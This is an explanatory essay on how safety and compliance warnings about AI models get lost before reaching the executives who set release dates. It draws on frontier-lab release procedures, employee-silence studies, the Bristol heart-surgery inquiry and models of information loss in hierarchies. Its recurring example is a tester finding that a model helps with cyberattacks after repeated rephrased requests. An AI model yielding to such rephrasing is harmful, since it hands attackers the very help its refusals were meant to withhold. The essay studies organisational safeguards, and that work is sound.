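# Why safety and compliance warnings fail to reach the people who set AI release dates

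## How should a safety or compliance problem reach the person who sets the release date?

In most companies that make complicated or hazardous products, the people who know the product best do not decide when it ships. An engineer, tester or compliance officer may know of a defect that should delay the release, but an executive several levels up who has never worked on the system sets the date. The same division exists in airlines, hospitals, space agencies, nuclear operators and software firms. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own version of it into published procedures. Sociologists, psychologists and accident investigators have studied what happens to warnings as they move up an organization, and most of their evidence comes from outside AI.

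Someone with technical knowledge makes a *safety objection* when they say that nobody has shown a system to be safe enough to release or run. For example, a tester might report that a new model, which should refuse to help with cyberattacks, helps after twenty minutes of rephrased requests. She does not have to prove that anyone will be harmed.

A *compliance constraint* is something that a law, a regulator, a contract or the company's own published policy requires before release. It can apply even when the software works as its builders intended. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes SyRI, a Dutch government system that used statistical risk profiles to look for benefit and tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague held the system and its legislation unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected that the legislation did not specify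 which objective facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk, a problem that an accuracy test would not have revealed.

The *decision-maker* is the person or body with authority to set or move the release date. At an AI company this is usually the chief executive, though a board may be able to overrule them. The people who run the launch calendar can look like decision-makers without having the authority to change its dates.

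### A release at a large AI developer

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published policies for managing the most serious risks of new models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in enough detail to follow one by one.

In the first stage, training, engineers build the model from data and then adjust its behaviour. They see things first-hand that no later reader will, such as an odd result halfway through a run or a shortcut the model took on a task. If the company's forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before it is finished, staff put a saved intermediate version through the same review as a finished model.

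Next, every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests for dangerous ability in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the acceleration of AI research. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. Staff compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report. The evaluators know how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and which results they distrust, which matters because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

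The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask human experts to investigate further. For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, the protections against each type of harm, how well those protections work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the protections inadequate and proposes stronger ones. It sees a wider range of the technical evidence than anyone else in the process, but nearly all of that evidence comes from other people in writing. Its instructions are to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

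The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Executives know about money, promises to customers and rivals' plans, which the testers mostly do not. They can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster", and they appoint its members and its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can call for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, the committee itself also has authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Directors rely on what management tells them and on the questions they think to ask.

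Any employee may also report a suspected breach of the framework. Employees may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, so a tester can find out, at least in outline, whether her finding was passed on.

A formal review process can delay a release, as a recent case at OpenAI shows. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, internal evaluations of the company's next model led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of its framework's two danger levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that level and disclosed that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections. The model came out two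 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, also describes an evaluation of the model's behaviour that could block even internal use, so review now begins well before the public release. All of this is the company's own account. It also concerns a measured ability with a threshold agreed in advance, which is the kind of problem the process was built to catch, and an engineer's unease about something that no test measures is harder to bring to the person who sets the release date.

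Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose work on system safety Dobbe applies to AI, says that anyone who controls a process needs the power to act, goals that include the safety limits, a way to observe the state of the process, and a working model of how it behaves. A chief executive's job comes with the power to act, but observing and understanding the process depend on what other people report. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the controller's model no longer matches the process.

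### Why a compliance constraint is easy to miss

A safety objection usually starts with one person who has noticed a problem. With compliance, there is often no such person, because the engineers know what the system does, the lawyers know what the rule requires, and the conflict appears only when somebody compares the two.

OpenAI's documents show how this can happen. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its legal department oversees updates to that text. The Preparedness Framework, which organises much of the technical testing, counts harm as severe only when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal text sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths,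 or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. It also lists harmful manipulation of the public as a risk, while the 2025 Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, and presumably someone there has the job of reconciling them. Still, an engineer who tests a model against only one document may miss a problem that the other covers.

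A similar gap can occur after a model is released. Suppose an engineer trains a released model further and regards this as routine improvement. Under OpenAI's commitments for Europe, a material change in a model's capabilities can oblige the company to reassess the model's risks and update its report on the model. The lawyer knows about that duty but may not know about the training or be able to judge whether the change is material. The engineer could explain both but has no reason to think anyone needs to know. A compliance warning may also need to reach people besides the chief executive, because an Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for compliance with the European code and its directors oversee the risk for European purposes.

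Putting everyone in one meeting does not reliably bring a safety or compliance problem to the attention of the person who sets the release date. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) cites work by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, who found that group members tend to hold back what only they know and spend the discussion on what everyone already knows. A launch meeting's agenda and assigned roles should help, but a fact is among the least likely to come up unprompted when one person knows it and only someone else could recognise its importance.

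### Four points at which a warning can be lost

Between the person who notices a problem and the person who can move the date, a warning can fail in four places.

1. The person who sees the problem never voices it.
2. The people who pass it on weaken it, by summarising, softening or dropping the caveats.
3. The decision-maker hears it and discounts it.
4. It arrives after the company has fixed the date, when acting on it has become expensive.

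In OpenAI's process, trainers and testers are the people most likely to stay silent about a problem. A warning is most likely to be weakened when their work is turned into reports and when the reports are turned into a recommendation. If a warning is discounted, that happens at the top. A warning can be late at any stage, because a company may announce or promise a date long before the tests are complete. The same warning can be affected at several of these points. For example, a tester who has seen the last two objections discounted may water down the third herself.

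A warning that nobody raised and one that was weakened on its way up look the same to the decision-maker, because both produce a clean report, but they need different remedies. Protecting people who speak up doesn't help when a warning reached the chief executive in full and changed nothing, and a stronger review board can't examine problems that nobody reported to it. To keep warnings from arriving too late, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing most of the work before the final training run. Developers would model the risks, set the tolerable level of risk and fix the thresholds by then, leaving only measurement and an open-ended search for new dangers for the training itself and the period before release. An objection would then rest on a limit that the company had accepted before it had a finished product to sell. The proposal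 helps less with dangers that nobody foresaw.

### Safety culture and psychological safety

Two terms come up constantly in this field, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

*Safety culture* means the shared values and practices that determine how an organisation treats hazards. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. It left the meaning vague until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". *Safety Culture* also said that a nuclear operator should tell all its staff that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary, and that large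 organisations should have independent internal safety units that report to senior management. This is a fairly direct answer to how a warning should reach the people in charge. The panel expected organisations to respond, "But this is what we do already", and included a long list of questions they could use to examine themselves.

Later accounts of safety culture are plainer. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of a report on American aviation, treats the priority an organisation gives to safety as the core of the idea. The chapter draws on the psychologist James Reason, who divided a good safety culture into four parts: people report problems, honest mistakes go unpunished, the organisation learns from what it hears, and it can adapt when it needs to.

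All of this is hard to measure. Surveys capture safety climate, which *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) likens to a mood, with safety culture as the underlying personality. They bring front-line worries to a chief executive relatively unfiltered by the managers in between, but they miss people who don't reply. After the safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its staff in 2023, officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. The National Academies report that only 37% had replied, compared with 70% or more in similar surveys at the US nuclear regulator. Staff who distrust their managers may well be among those who did not answer.

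*Psychological safety* is a narrower idea. Edmondson defines it as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, which in practice means that nobody expects punishment or ridicule for speaking up. It does not mean niceness, low standards or closeness, and members of a tight-knit group may be less willing to disagree with one another. In her earlier research on hospital teams, one nurse said of drug errors that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while another in the same hospital said "You get put on trial!" Her 1999 study of 51 teams in one manufacturing company found that teams with more psychological safety more often asked for help, sought feedback and discussed errors, and that these habits were associated with better performance. The finding is a correlation within a single firm. It also concerns only teams, and a tester who can speak freely in her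 own team may still have her warning stopped two levels above it.

### Westrum's three types of organisation

In 1988 the sociologist Ron Westrum proposed classifying organisations by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. He traced the differences to what leaders care about, since staff see what their leaders reward and adjust their behaviour to match.

In a *pathological* organisation, leaders care most about their own power, and people treat information as a weapon or a liability. In a *bureaucratic* one, leaders care about rules and departmental territory, so news travels only as fast as the official channels allow. In a *generative* one, leaders care about the mission, and information goes to whoever needs it. DORA, a research programme on software delivery that adopted the typology, summarises the difference by how organisations treat messengers: pathological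 ones punish them, bureaucratic ones neglect them, and generative ones train them.

Suppose a tester finds that a model complies with requests it should refuse when they are rephrased. A pathological manager tells her she is not a team player. In a bureaucracy, her report goes through the correct channel, but the committee that reads it meets after the launch. A generative manager takes the report directly to the person who owns the release, then asks whether the company's other models have the same weakness. Westrum would count that question as a "global fix", near the top of a scale of responses that starts with suppressing the problem.

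Westrum's three types are easy to recognise, but he himself has described systematic tests of them as rare. The supporting evidence he found most striking was Edmondson's comparison of eight hospital departments, where error reporting was about ten times higher in the most open department than in the most hierarchical. More reports do not mean fewer errors, though, and a follow-up study did not confirm an early finding that linked cooperation in intensive care units to lower mortality. It seems reasonable to use the three types to describe how bad news travels, but to be more cautious about using them to predict accidents.

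### Did the managers know?

Many sociologists favour a structural explanation of disasters, in which ordinary people cause them by following ordinary procedures. The more usual explanation is that managers knew the danger and traded lives for money. The sociologist Diane Vaughan supplied two of the main ideas behind the structural explanation. *Structural secrecy* means that hierarchy and the division of labour hide information without anyone intending it. *Normalisation of deviance* means that people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong.

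The right remedy depends largely on why warnings fail in a given case. Heavier fines and the threat of prosecution should influence managers who weigh the risks of ignoring a warning against the benefits. If the organization's structure is what stops warnings, penalties may do little, and they could make matters worse by giving everyone a reason not to write things down.

A trade-off between safety and other goals doesn't by itself show whether a decision came from calculation or from the organization's structure. The National Academies observe that an airline can be completely safe only by not flying, and OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the task of accepting the remaining risk. The information the decision-maker received before the decision, and its wording, are more revealing. A memo that compares expected injuries with the cost of delay is strong evidence of calculation, and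 so is a risk estimate that circulated among executives while the regulator received a milder one. Structure is the likelier explanation if minutes show engineers and managers arguing in good faith over whether the data reveal a problem, or if a warning was sharp in the test report but missing from the summary. It also helps to know whether the managers followed the company's own rules.

Hindsight distorts all of this evidence. Dobbe notes that people tend to ask what an operator did wrong, when the better question is what made sense in the circumstances. Executives can be judged just as unfairly. Once harm has occurred, one memo stands out from a hundred others. A fair test would compare it with similar warnings that came before uneventful releases, but investigators seldom have those.

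Some cases will not fit either account. A manager can avoid knowing about problems by rewarding good news and implying that objections should not be put in writing. The records would then contain no warning, and the failure would look structural even though someone had chosen that structure. The best evidence is probably what happened to the first person who used the official channel, and whether anyone used it again.

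## Why do people who see a problem keep quiet?

A tester who thinks a release is unsafe has to decide whether to tell anyone who could delay it. If she speaks up, she immediately faces an awkward meeting, an annoyed manager and perhaps a reputation for being difficult. The benefit is uncertain, since the launch may go ahead anyway and the danger may never materialise. It also comes later and goes mostly to users she will never meet. Even if her warning prevents an accident, she gets little credit, because her colleagues remember the delay but never see the accident it prevented.

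Researchers speak of *employee silence* when someone withholds a work-related concern from people who could act on it. A simple inequality captures the choice. The tester speaks up if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that her warning changes the decision, b is the value she puts on preventing the harm, and c is what speaking costs her. If c is high, she is afraid. If p is close to zero, she thinks speaking is pointless and will keep quiet even when nobody would punish her. A company that promises not to retaliate lowers c and does nothing for p. Silence becomes easier still when several colleagues know about the same problem, because each can leave the job to someone else.

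People rarely weigh the costs and benefits of speaking up. According to *Silenced by Fear*, an analysis of fear at work, employees do so deliberately only when the fear is mild and they have plenty of time. Otherwise they rely on an existing belief that speaking up is dangerous, and with repetition silence becomes a habit that continues without a new threat. A new policy may therefore take a long time to change behavior, even if it has made speaking up safer.

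### What employees do not tell their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up in their current organisation.

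The subject people most often felt unable to raise was the competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Problems with how the organisation worked, the category closest to a safety objection, came second at 35%. One man at a not-for-profit said that when staff found holes in the research process, they generally didn't tell the project directors.

When asked what they feared about speaking up, 30% of the employees mentioned being labeled something like a "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% mentioned damaging relationships they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, 22.5% mentioned retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% worried about hurting someone else. Many also pointed to their own inexperience or low rank. A rule against dismissing people who speak up would help with the fear of retaliation but do little about the other fears.

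Being labeled a troublemaker has lasting effects. Milliken and her co-authors suggest, in a part of the paper they call speculative, that colleagues interpret everything a known troublemaker does in light of the label. They suggest that colleagues also share less information with her and cooperate less, so her work suffers and her credibility falls further. If that is right, an engineer who expects to find several problems in a year has a reason to save her credibility for the worst one, even though she may never be sure which one that is.

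People also learned from one another to keep quiet. Of the 34 who had held back, 26 believed their co-workers knew about the same issue and were just as uncomfortable raising it. A woman at a financial firm kept quiet because her boss had already told a colleague who raised the matter not to expect any more.

The 85% figure may be too high. The researchers recruited from four part-time MBA classes and told the students what the study was about, so people with a story to tell may have been more likely to volunteer. The figure also counts anyone who had *ever* held back. A General Medical Council survey instead asked British trainee doctors how they felt, and 21% were uncomfortable raising concerns with senior colleagues, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Large numbers of medical trainees uncomfortable raising concerns with senior colleagues*. It seems that nearly everyone holds back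 occasionally but only a minority are chronically uncomfortable speaking up, and the size of that minority varies between workplaces.

### Rules that nobody announced

Employees with reasonable bosses keep quiet too. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, trace some of this to beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper, which people take for granted and seldom examine. They ran four studies. The first used interviews at a large corporation to identify the beliefs, the second used a survey to see whether people elsewhere held them, and the last two developed ways to measure five of them. The measures helped to predict silence beyond what other factors already explained. Agility Visual, a vendor, reprints sample wording from the paper, which comes to roughly this:

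- Someone who helped create a process will take offence if you suggest changing it.
- You shouldn't raise a problem unless you have solid data or a solution.
- Raising a problem in front of your boss's superiors makes your boss look bad.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of the group by speaking up without advance notice.
- Going along quietly pays better than pointing out what the organisation could improve.

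A tester who raises a concern at a launch meeting could break all five rules at once. She has to criticise a system to the people who built it, in front of her manager and her manager's superiors, often with incomplete evidence and no fix to offer. The rule about solid data probably harms safety the most, because early signs of danger tend to be weak and the person who sees them may lack the time or access to gather stronger evidence.

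People who obey these rules don't always feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson, who write that reluctance can feel more like "a sense of inappropriateness". A manager who says that her door is always open addresses the worry about punishment, but not the belief that it would be rude to come in.

### Does the boss's manner make a difference?

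Interviews and surveys can't easily show whether a superior's behaviour causes silence, because timid people may remember their bosses as harsher. Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They taught 55 medical students on a surgical simulator to burn before cutting. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. With 28 students, the surgeon followed an encouraging script, with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later, the surgeon told every student to cut without burning.

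In the encouraged group, 23 of the 28 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of the 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. All of them had just learned the correct order, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap, and personality tests found no significant difference between the groups. However, the experiment had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. Most managers also discourage questions less directly than "Save questions for next time," which is nearly an order to be quiet.

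In a similar experiment, reported in *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) put residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, through a simulated airway emergency in which a senior anaesthetist made wrong decisions. Whether the senior doctor behaved hierarchically or inclusively made no significant difference to how likely the residents were to speak up. Perhaps residents have already learned on the job what happens to people who challenge a senior doctor, and a few minutes of inclusive behaviour can't undo that. An emergency also leaves little time to think. These are guesses, but they give a reason not to expect much from a friendly remark at the start of a launch meeting.

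Rank matters as well as manner. Martinez (2017) surveyed 1,800 interns and residents at six American academic medical centres, of whom 47% replied. As Murphy, in *To err is human. To speak up?*, reports, residents were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior physician than by a nurse or a peer. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, and NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes their main finding, that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence. The effect was much weaker among employees who regarded their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*

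### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

Silence also distorts the numbers that managers use to look for problems. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compares drug errors in eight hospital units. Edmondson had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading charts daily, visiting the units informally and collecting confidential reports. They found more errors in units where staff thought better of their nurse manager, and the correlation between the error rate and the manager's coaching was 0.74.

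Edmondson favoured the explanation that staff with good managers hide fewer mistakes, rather than that good managers cause mistakes, and one detail of the data supports this. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them. For errors that the investigators also found in the charts, where staff had less chance to hide them, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by openness and got the same order except for one unit out of place.

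Eight units is a very small sample, though, and a direct survey measure of willingness to report was not significantly related to the error rate. Edmondson also concedes that her data can't separate the errors people made from the errors anyone detected. Still, the study gives a strong reason to distrust low counts. An executive who compares teams by their number of open safety issues may reward a team that has stopped reporting them, and the other teams will notice which team was rewarded.

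### The Bristol Royal Infirmary

The children's heart surgery service in Bristol, England, shows what can happen when someone does speak up and his colleagues see the result. According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001), between 30 and 35 more children under one died there after open-heart surgery from 1991 to 1995 than in a typical English unit. Stephen Bolsin, who became a consultant anaesthetist there in September 1988, thought the operations took too long and kept children on bypass for too long compared with what he had seen at the Brompton Hospital.

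The inquiry's chapter *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* traces whom he told about his concerns. The witnesses disagreed about several of these conversations.

| When | Whom Bolsin told | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1989 | Cedric Prys-Roberts, professor of anaesthesia | Advised him to keep a record |
| Summer 1990 | Brian Williams, head of the anaesthesia division | Recalled that Bolsin had no data at the time |
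| August 1990 | John Roylance, district general manager and later the hospital trust's chief executive | Took the letter to be about another subject |
| 1991 | Peter Baskett, president of the anaesthetists' national association | Told him to "keep his head down", by Bolsin's account |
| July 1991 | An audit meeting of surgeons, cardiologists and anaesthetists | A colleague told him not to take minutes again |
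| October 1991 | Prys-Roberts, this time with mortality data | Advised him to go on keeping accurate records, and agreed to speak to Roylance informally |
| Spring 1992 | Kathleen Orchard, general manager for surgery | Remembered a "worry" rather than a serious concern |

Bolsin's letter of August 1990 was the most direct of these attempts. In it, he objected to a misleading statement in the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, and added that its mortality for open-heart surgery on babies was among the highest in the country. Roylance telephoned him about the application but did not think the letter called for an investigation of the surgery. Bolsin said Mr Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, then rebuked him at a meeting for taking the figures to outsiders. Wisheart denied that the meeting took place. Williams recalled that nobody supported the way Bolsin had raised the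 issue, though everyone supported his efforts to get better data.

Prys-Roberts told the inquiry that all the cardiac anaesthetists, not only Bolsin, had expressed concerns at some stage, and in 1991 some younger ones took theirs to colleagues in Southampton. When Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began to analyse the results, they discussed telling the surgeons but, by Black's account, Bolsin argued that this would impede the work. His reasons are easy to understand given how his letter and minutes had been received, but it meant withholding the analysis from the surgeons, who were best placed to stop operating.

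It was hard to know what people outside the hospital would have accepted as a warning. Norman Halliday, medical secretary of the national group that oversaw specialist units, told the inquiry that he could not pursue a Welsh professor's complaint in 1986 because it came without supporting evidence. He received Bristol's death rates in 1992 but did not act on them either, because he saw no particular value in figures alone and nobody had told him they indicated a problem.

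The inquiry described a "club culture" in which a few individuals held too much control. It did not blame bad people, and it rejected underfunding as a sufficient explanation because other units were just as short of money. Roylance had created nearly independent departments and let it be known that staff should not bring problems to him. No outside body was checking the quality of care, because the Royal College of Surgeons and the national group each thought someone else was doing it. In terms of the inequality, p was close to zero for almost anyone at Bristol who considered speaking, and Bolsin's experience had shown them that c was substantial. The inquiry found that the hospital had enough information from the late 1980s onwards to raise questions about the death rate, "had the mindset to do so existed".

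### Silence among software and AI workers

For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews at a large American high-tech company, in units chosen for their high or low scores on the company's own "speak up" survey. Earlier research had focused on immediate supervisors and top management, but they found that leaders two to five levels above an employee also influence whether she speaks up. Employees with a good team leader may therefore still keep quiet if a vice-president has a reputation for reacting badly.

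*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) draws on interviews with eight people who build complex systems, advise those who do, or teach the subject. The researchers had approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections. Two of the eight asked to see the questions beforehand so they could get approval to talk. The researchers suspected the topic was sensitive because admitting knowledge of a risk can create legal liability.

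According to the interviews, some organisations had avoided looking for hazards because finding them might make the company culpable. This gives employees a reason to keep quiet even when their boss is approachable, since a written warning can itself look like a legal problem. A systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from safety staff they considered not technical enough. Another team left its designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

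One company tried to change the incentives by paying a bonus to any employee who predicted a failure that later occurred. This gives employees who speak up a share of the benefit, but an engineer whose warning leads to a fix gets nothing because the failure never occurs.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and they predate ChatGPT and the safety frameworks that the largest AI companies now publish. Later, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. Telling an outside researcher about a concern is less risky than telling the executive responsible for the launch, particularly in an industry where OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign restrictive exit agreements.

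### Is silence often a sound judgement?

A worker who says nothing may have decided, correctly, that her concern is minor. A complicated product can have hundreds of small faults, and if everyone escalated every doubt, the serious ones would be hard to pick out. Some of the silence that Milliken's team recorded had nothing to do with hazards. One consultant, for example, never reported a co-worker for spending three hours at the opera.

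There is evidence that people do make this kind of judgement. The 18 surgical residents interviewed for *Young Surgeons on Speaking Up* (2016) said that the risk of harm and the quality of the evidence affected whether they challenged a supervisor. Bristol also gives the objection some support. Bolsin and Black had to withdraw one comparison after someone found an error in their figures. In a table the surgeons prepared in 1991, the death rate for open-heart surgery on babies was 32.2% for 1984 to 1989, compared with 21.2% nationally, but only 12.8% for 1990. A reasonable doctor could have concluded that the problem was over, but the rate rose to 30% in 1991.

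However, silence seems to depend a lot on who is listening, so it probably doesn't mainly reflect how serious the problem is. Barzallo Salazar's students all received the same dangerous instruction, and the proportion who went along with it rose from 18% to 70% when the surgeon was discouraging. The residents in Martinez's survey were more willing to challenge a nurse than a senior physician. Milliken's interviewees said they had kept quiet about things they considered important. The surgical residents said that both a supervisor's approachability and the risk of harm affected whether they spoke up.

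The person who judges whether a concern is minor is also the one who would suffer for raising it, so she has a motive to decide that it is. A colleague may be the only one who knows the facts that would show it is serious. None of these studies tested whether the concerns people withheld were correct, so they don't show what share of them a company could safely miss.

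## How does a warning change on its way up?

Suppose the tester does speak up. She tells her team leader that the new model helps with cyberattacks if a user keeps rephrasing the request, that this happened in seven of her forty attempts, and that she ran out of time to test any language but English. After the warning passes through three managers, the chief executive reads one line: "Some residual misuse risk, mitigations in progress." Nobody lied to him. The team leader left out the other languages because there was no result to report, a director cut the numbers to keep the summary to a page, and a vice-president added the mention of mitigations because engineers were working on them.

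### The arithmetic of layers

Economists took up this kind of loss in the 1960s, mostly to explain why large organisations are hard to run. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that officials inevitably distort what they relay to their superiors, and that the distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out. People at the top may then get an over-optimistic picture that reflects their own wishes. He expanded the theory into a book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). In the same year, Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, put the accumulation into a formula. If each person passes on a share *a* of the content, and *n* people pass it on in turn, then

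share that reaches the top = aⁿ

To find out what stops firms from growing indefinitely, Williamson defined *a* as the share of a boss's intentions that a subordinate carries out. He expected similar losses in information on its way up.

| Hand-offs | Each passes on 90% | Each passes on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% |
| 12 | 28% | 7% |

Twelve layers is realistic for a large bureaucracy. In *People on People on People*, Light (2017) counted twelve formal layers above American air traffic controllers in 2002, six of them at headquarters in Washington, and nine above nurses in veterans' hospitals.

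Williamson's evidence for the loss came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reprints Williamson's account of these experiments, including Bartlett's remark that people in the chains often felt sure they had kept everything important. Asking managers to be honest may therefore not fix the problem, since most of Bartlett's volunteers were presumably honest too.

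Under the formula, the final share rises if each person passes on more or if the chain has fewer hand-offs. With five hand-offs, training everyone to pass on 90% instead of 80% raises the final share from 33% to 59%. Keeping the rate at 80% but cutting the chain to two hand-offs raises it to 64%. However, with fewer layers, each manager supervises more people. A hundred workers need three levels if every manager has ten subordinates, and four levels if every manager has five. A manager with ten subordinates has less time to listen to each, so reducing *n* may also reduce *a*.

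Nobody knows what *a* is in a real company, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) wrote in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* that little was known about how hierarchy affects managers' willingness to pass information upward. The formula also treats all content as equally valuable. A summary could keep 90% of the tester's report and lose only the sentence about untested languages, which might be the part that ought to delay the launch. But a hierarchy is meant to lose some information, because a chief executive would learn less from every test log in full than from a decent summary.

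The formula also leaves out correction. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that good monitoring could keep errors from building up, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring makes a copy more faithful than its original. This is true of copies, but an executive can sometimes get the original warning by calling the tester. Downs similarly wrote that channels that bypass the middle levels look inefficient but are necessary, because they let people at the top check how much distortion the official channels add.

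Perhaps the formula's largest omission is motive. It describes a message degrading as people pass it along, but doesn't account for any reasons they might have to change it. Williamson thought the loss would occur even if everyone shared the same goals, and would be worse if they did not.

### Can a manager correct for an engineer's bias?

When an engineer always asks for a week more than the manager thinks justified, the manager can't recover the truth by subtracting a week. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an adviser with private information can credibly convey only a rough version of what she knows when she wants a different decision from the person she advises, faces no penalty for what she says, and can't prove it. That version gets rougher as their disagreement grows.

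Suppose a launch needs a delay of between 0 and 10 weeks, with every length equally likely. The needed delay is the one the manager would choose if he knew everything the engineer knows. Only she knows its length. She is more cautious than he is, so she always wants one week more than the needed delay, and both of them know this.

Exact figures are the first thing a warning loses. Suppose a problem needs four weeks, but the employee reporting it wants five. If her manager believed any number she gave, she would say five. He would learn to subtract one, so she would say six. They would never reach a point where she reports exact numbers and he understands them.

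A vaguer report can survive. Suppose she says only whether the needed delay is under or over some cutoff, *x*. On hearing "under", the manager picks the middle of the range from 0 to *x*, which is x/2. On hearing "over", he picks the middle of the range from *x* to 10, which is (x + 10)/2. For her to have no reason to lie on either side of the cutoff, she must be indifferent between the two answers when the needed delay is exactly *x*. In that case she wants x + 1 weeks, which must therefore lie halfway between his two answers:

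x + 1 = ½ × [x/2 + (x + 10)/2]

This gives x = 3. She can credibly say "under 3 weeks" or "over 3 weeks", and he answers with 1.5 or 6.5 weeks. If the problem needs two weeks, she would like three, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so she truthfully says "under". If it needs four, she would like five, which is closer to 6.5, so she truthfully says "over".

No third message is possible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes on the model, derives an equation which implies that each range must be longer than the one before by four times the gap between what the two people want. With a gap of one week, three ranges would take up at least 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 weeks, and there are only ten. The same equation gives the results for other gaps:

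| Engineer wants this much more | Most messages she can credibly send | Manager's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 weeks | Three: under 1.3, 1.3 to 4.7, over 4.7 | 0.7, 3 or 7.3 weeks |
| 1 week | Two: under 3, over 3 | 1.5 or 6.5 weeks |
| 2 weeks | Two: under 1, over 1 | 0.5 or 5.5 weeks |
| 2.5 weeks | None | Always 5 weeks |

At a gap of 2.5 weeks, the cutoff falls to zero. The engineer would say "over" whatever she had found, so the manager learns nothing from the word. He picks five weeks, the middle of the full range, whether the product is ready today or needs ten more weeks.

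Serious warnings lose the most precision. If an engineer wants a delay one week longer than her boss does, she gets 6.5 weeks for a problem that needs nine, the same as for one that needs four. She can be more precise about small delays, because nobody suspects a cautious person of understating a problem. The pattern reverses for a project manager who wants a delay one week shorter than the boss does. He can credibly say "under 7 weeks" or "over 7 weeks", so his bad news is more precise than his reassurance. Executives who pay special attention when a habitual optimist asks for more time seem to be reasoning correctly.

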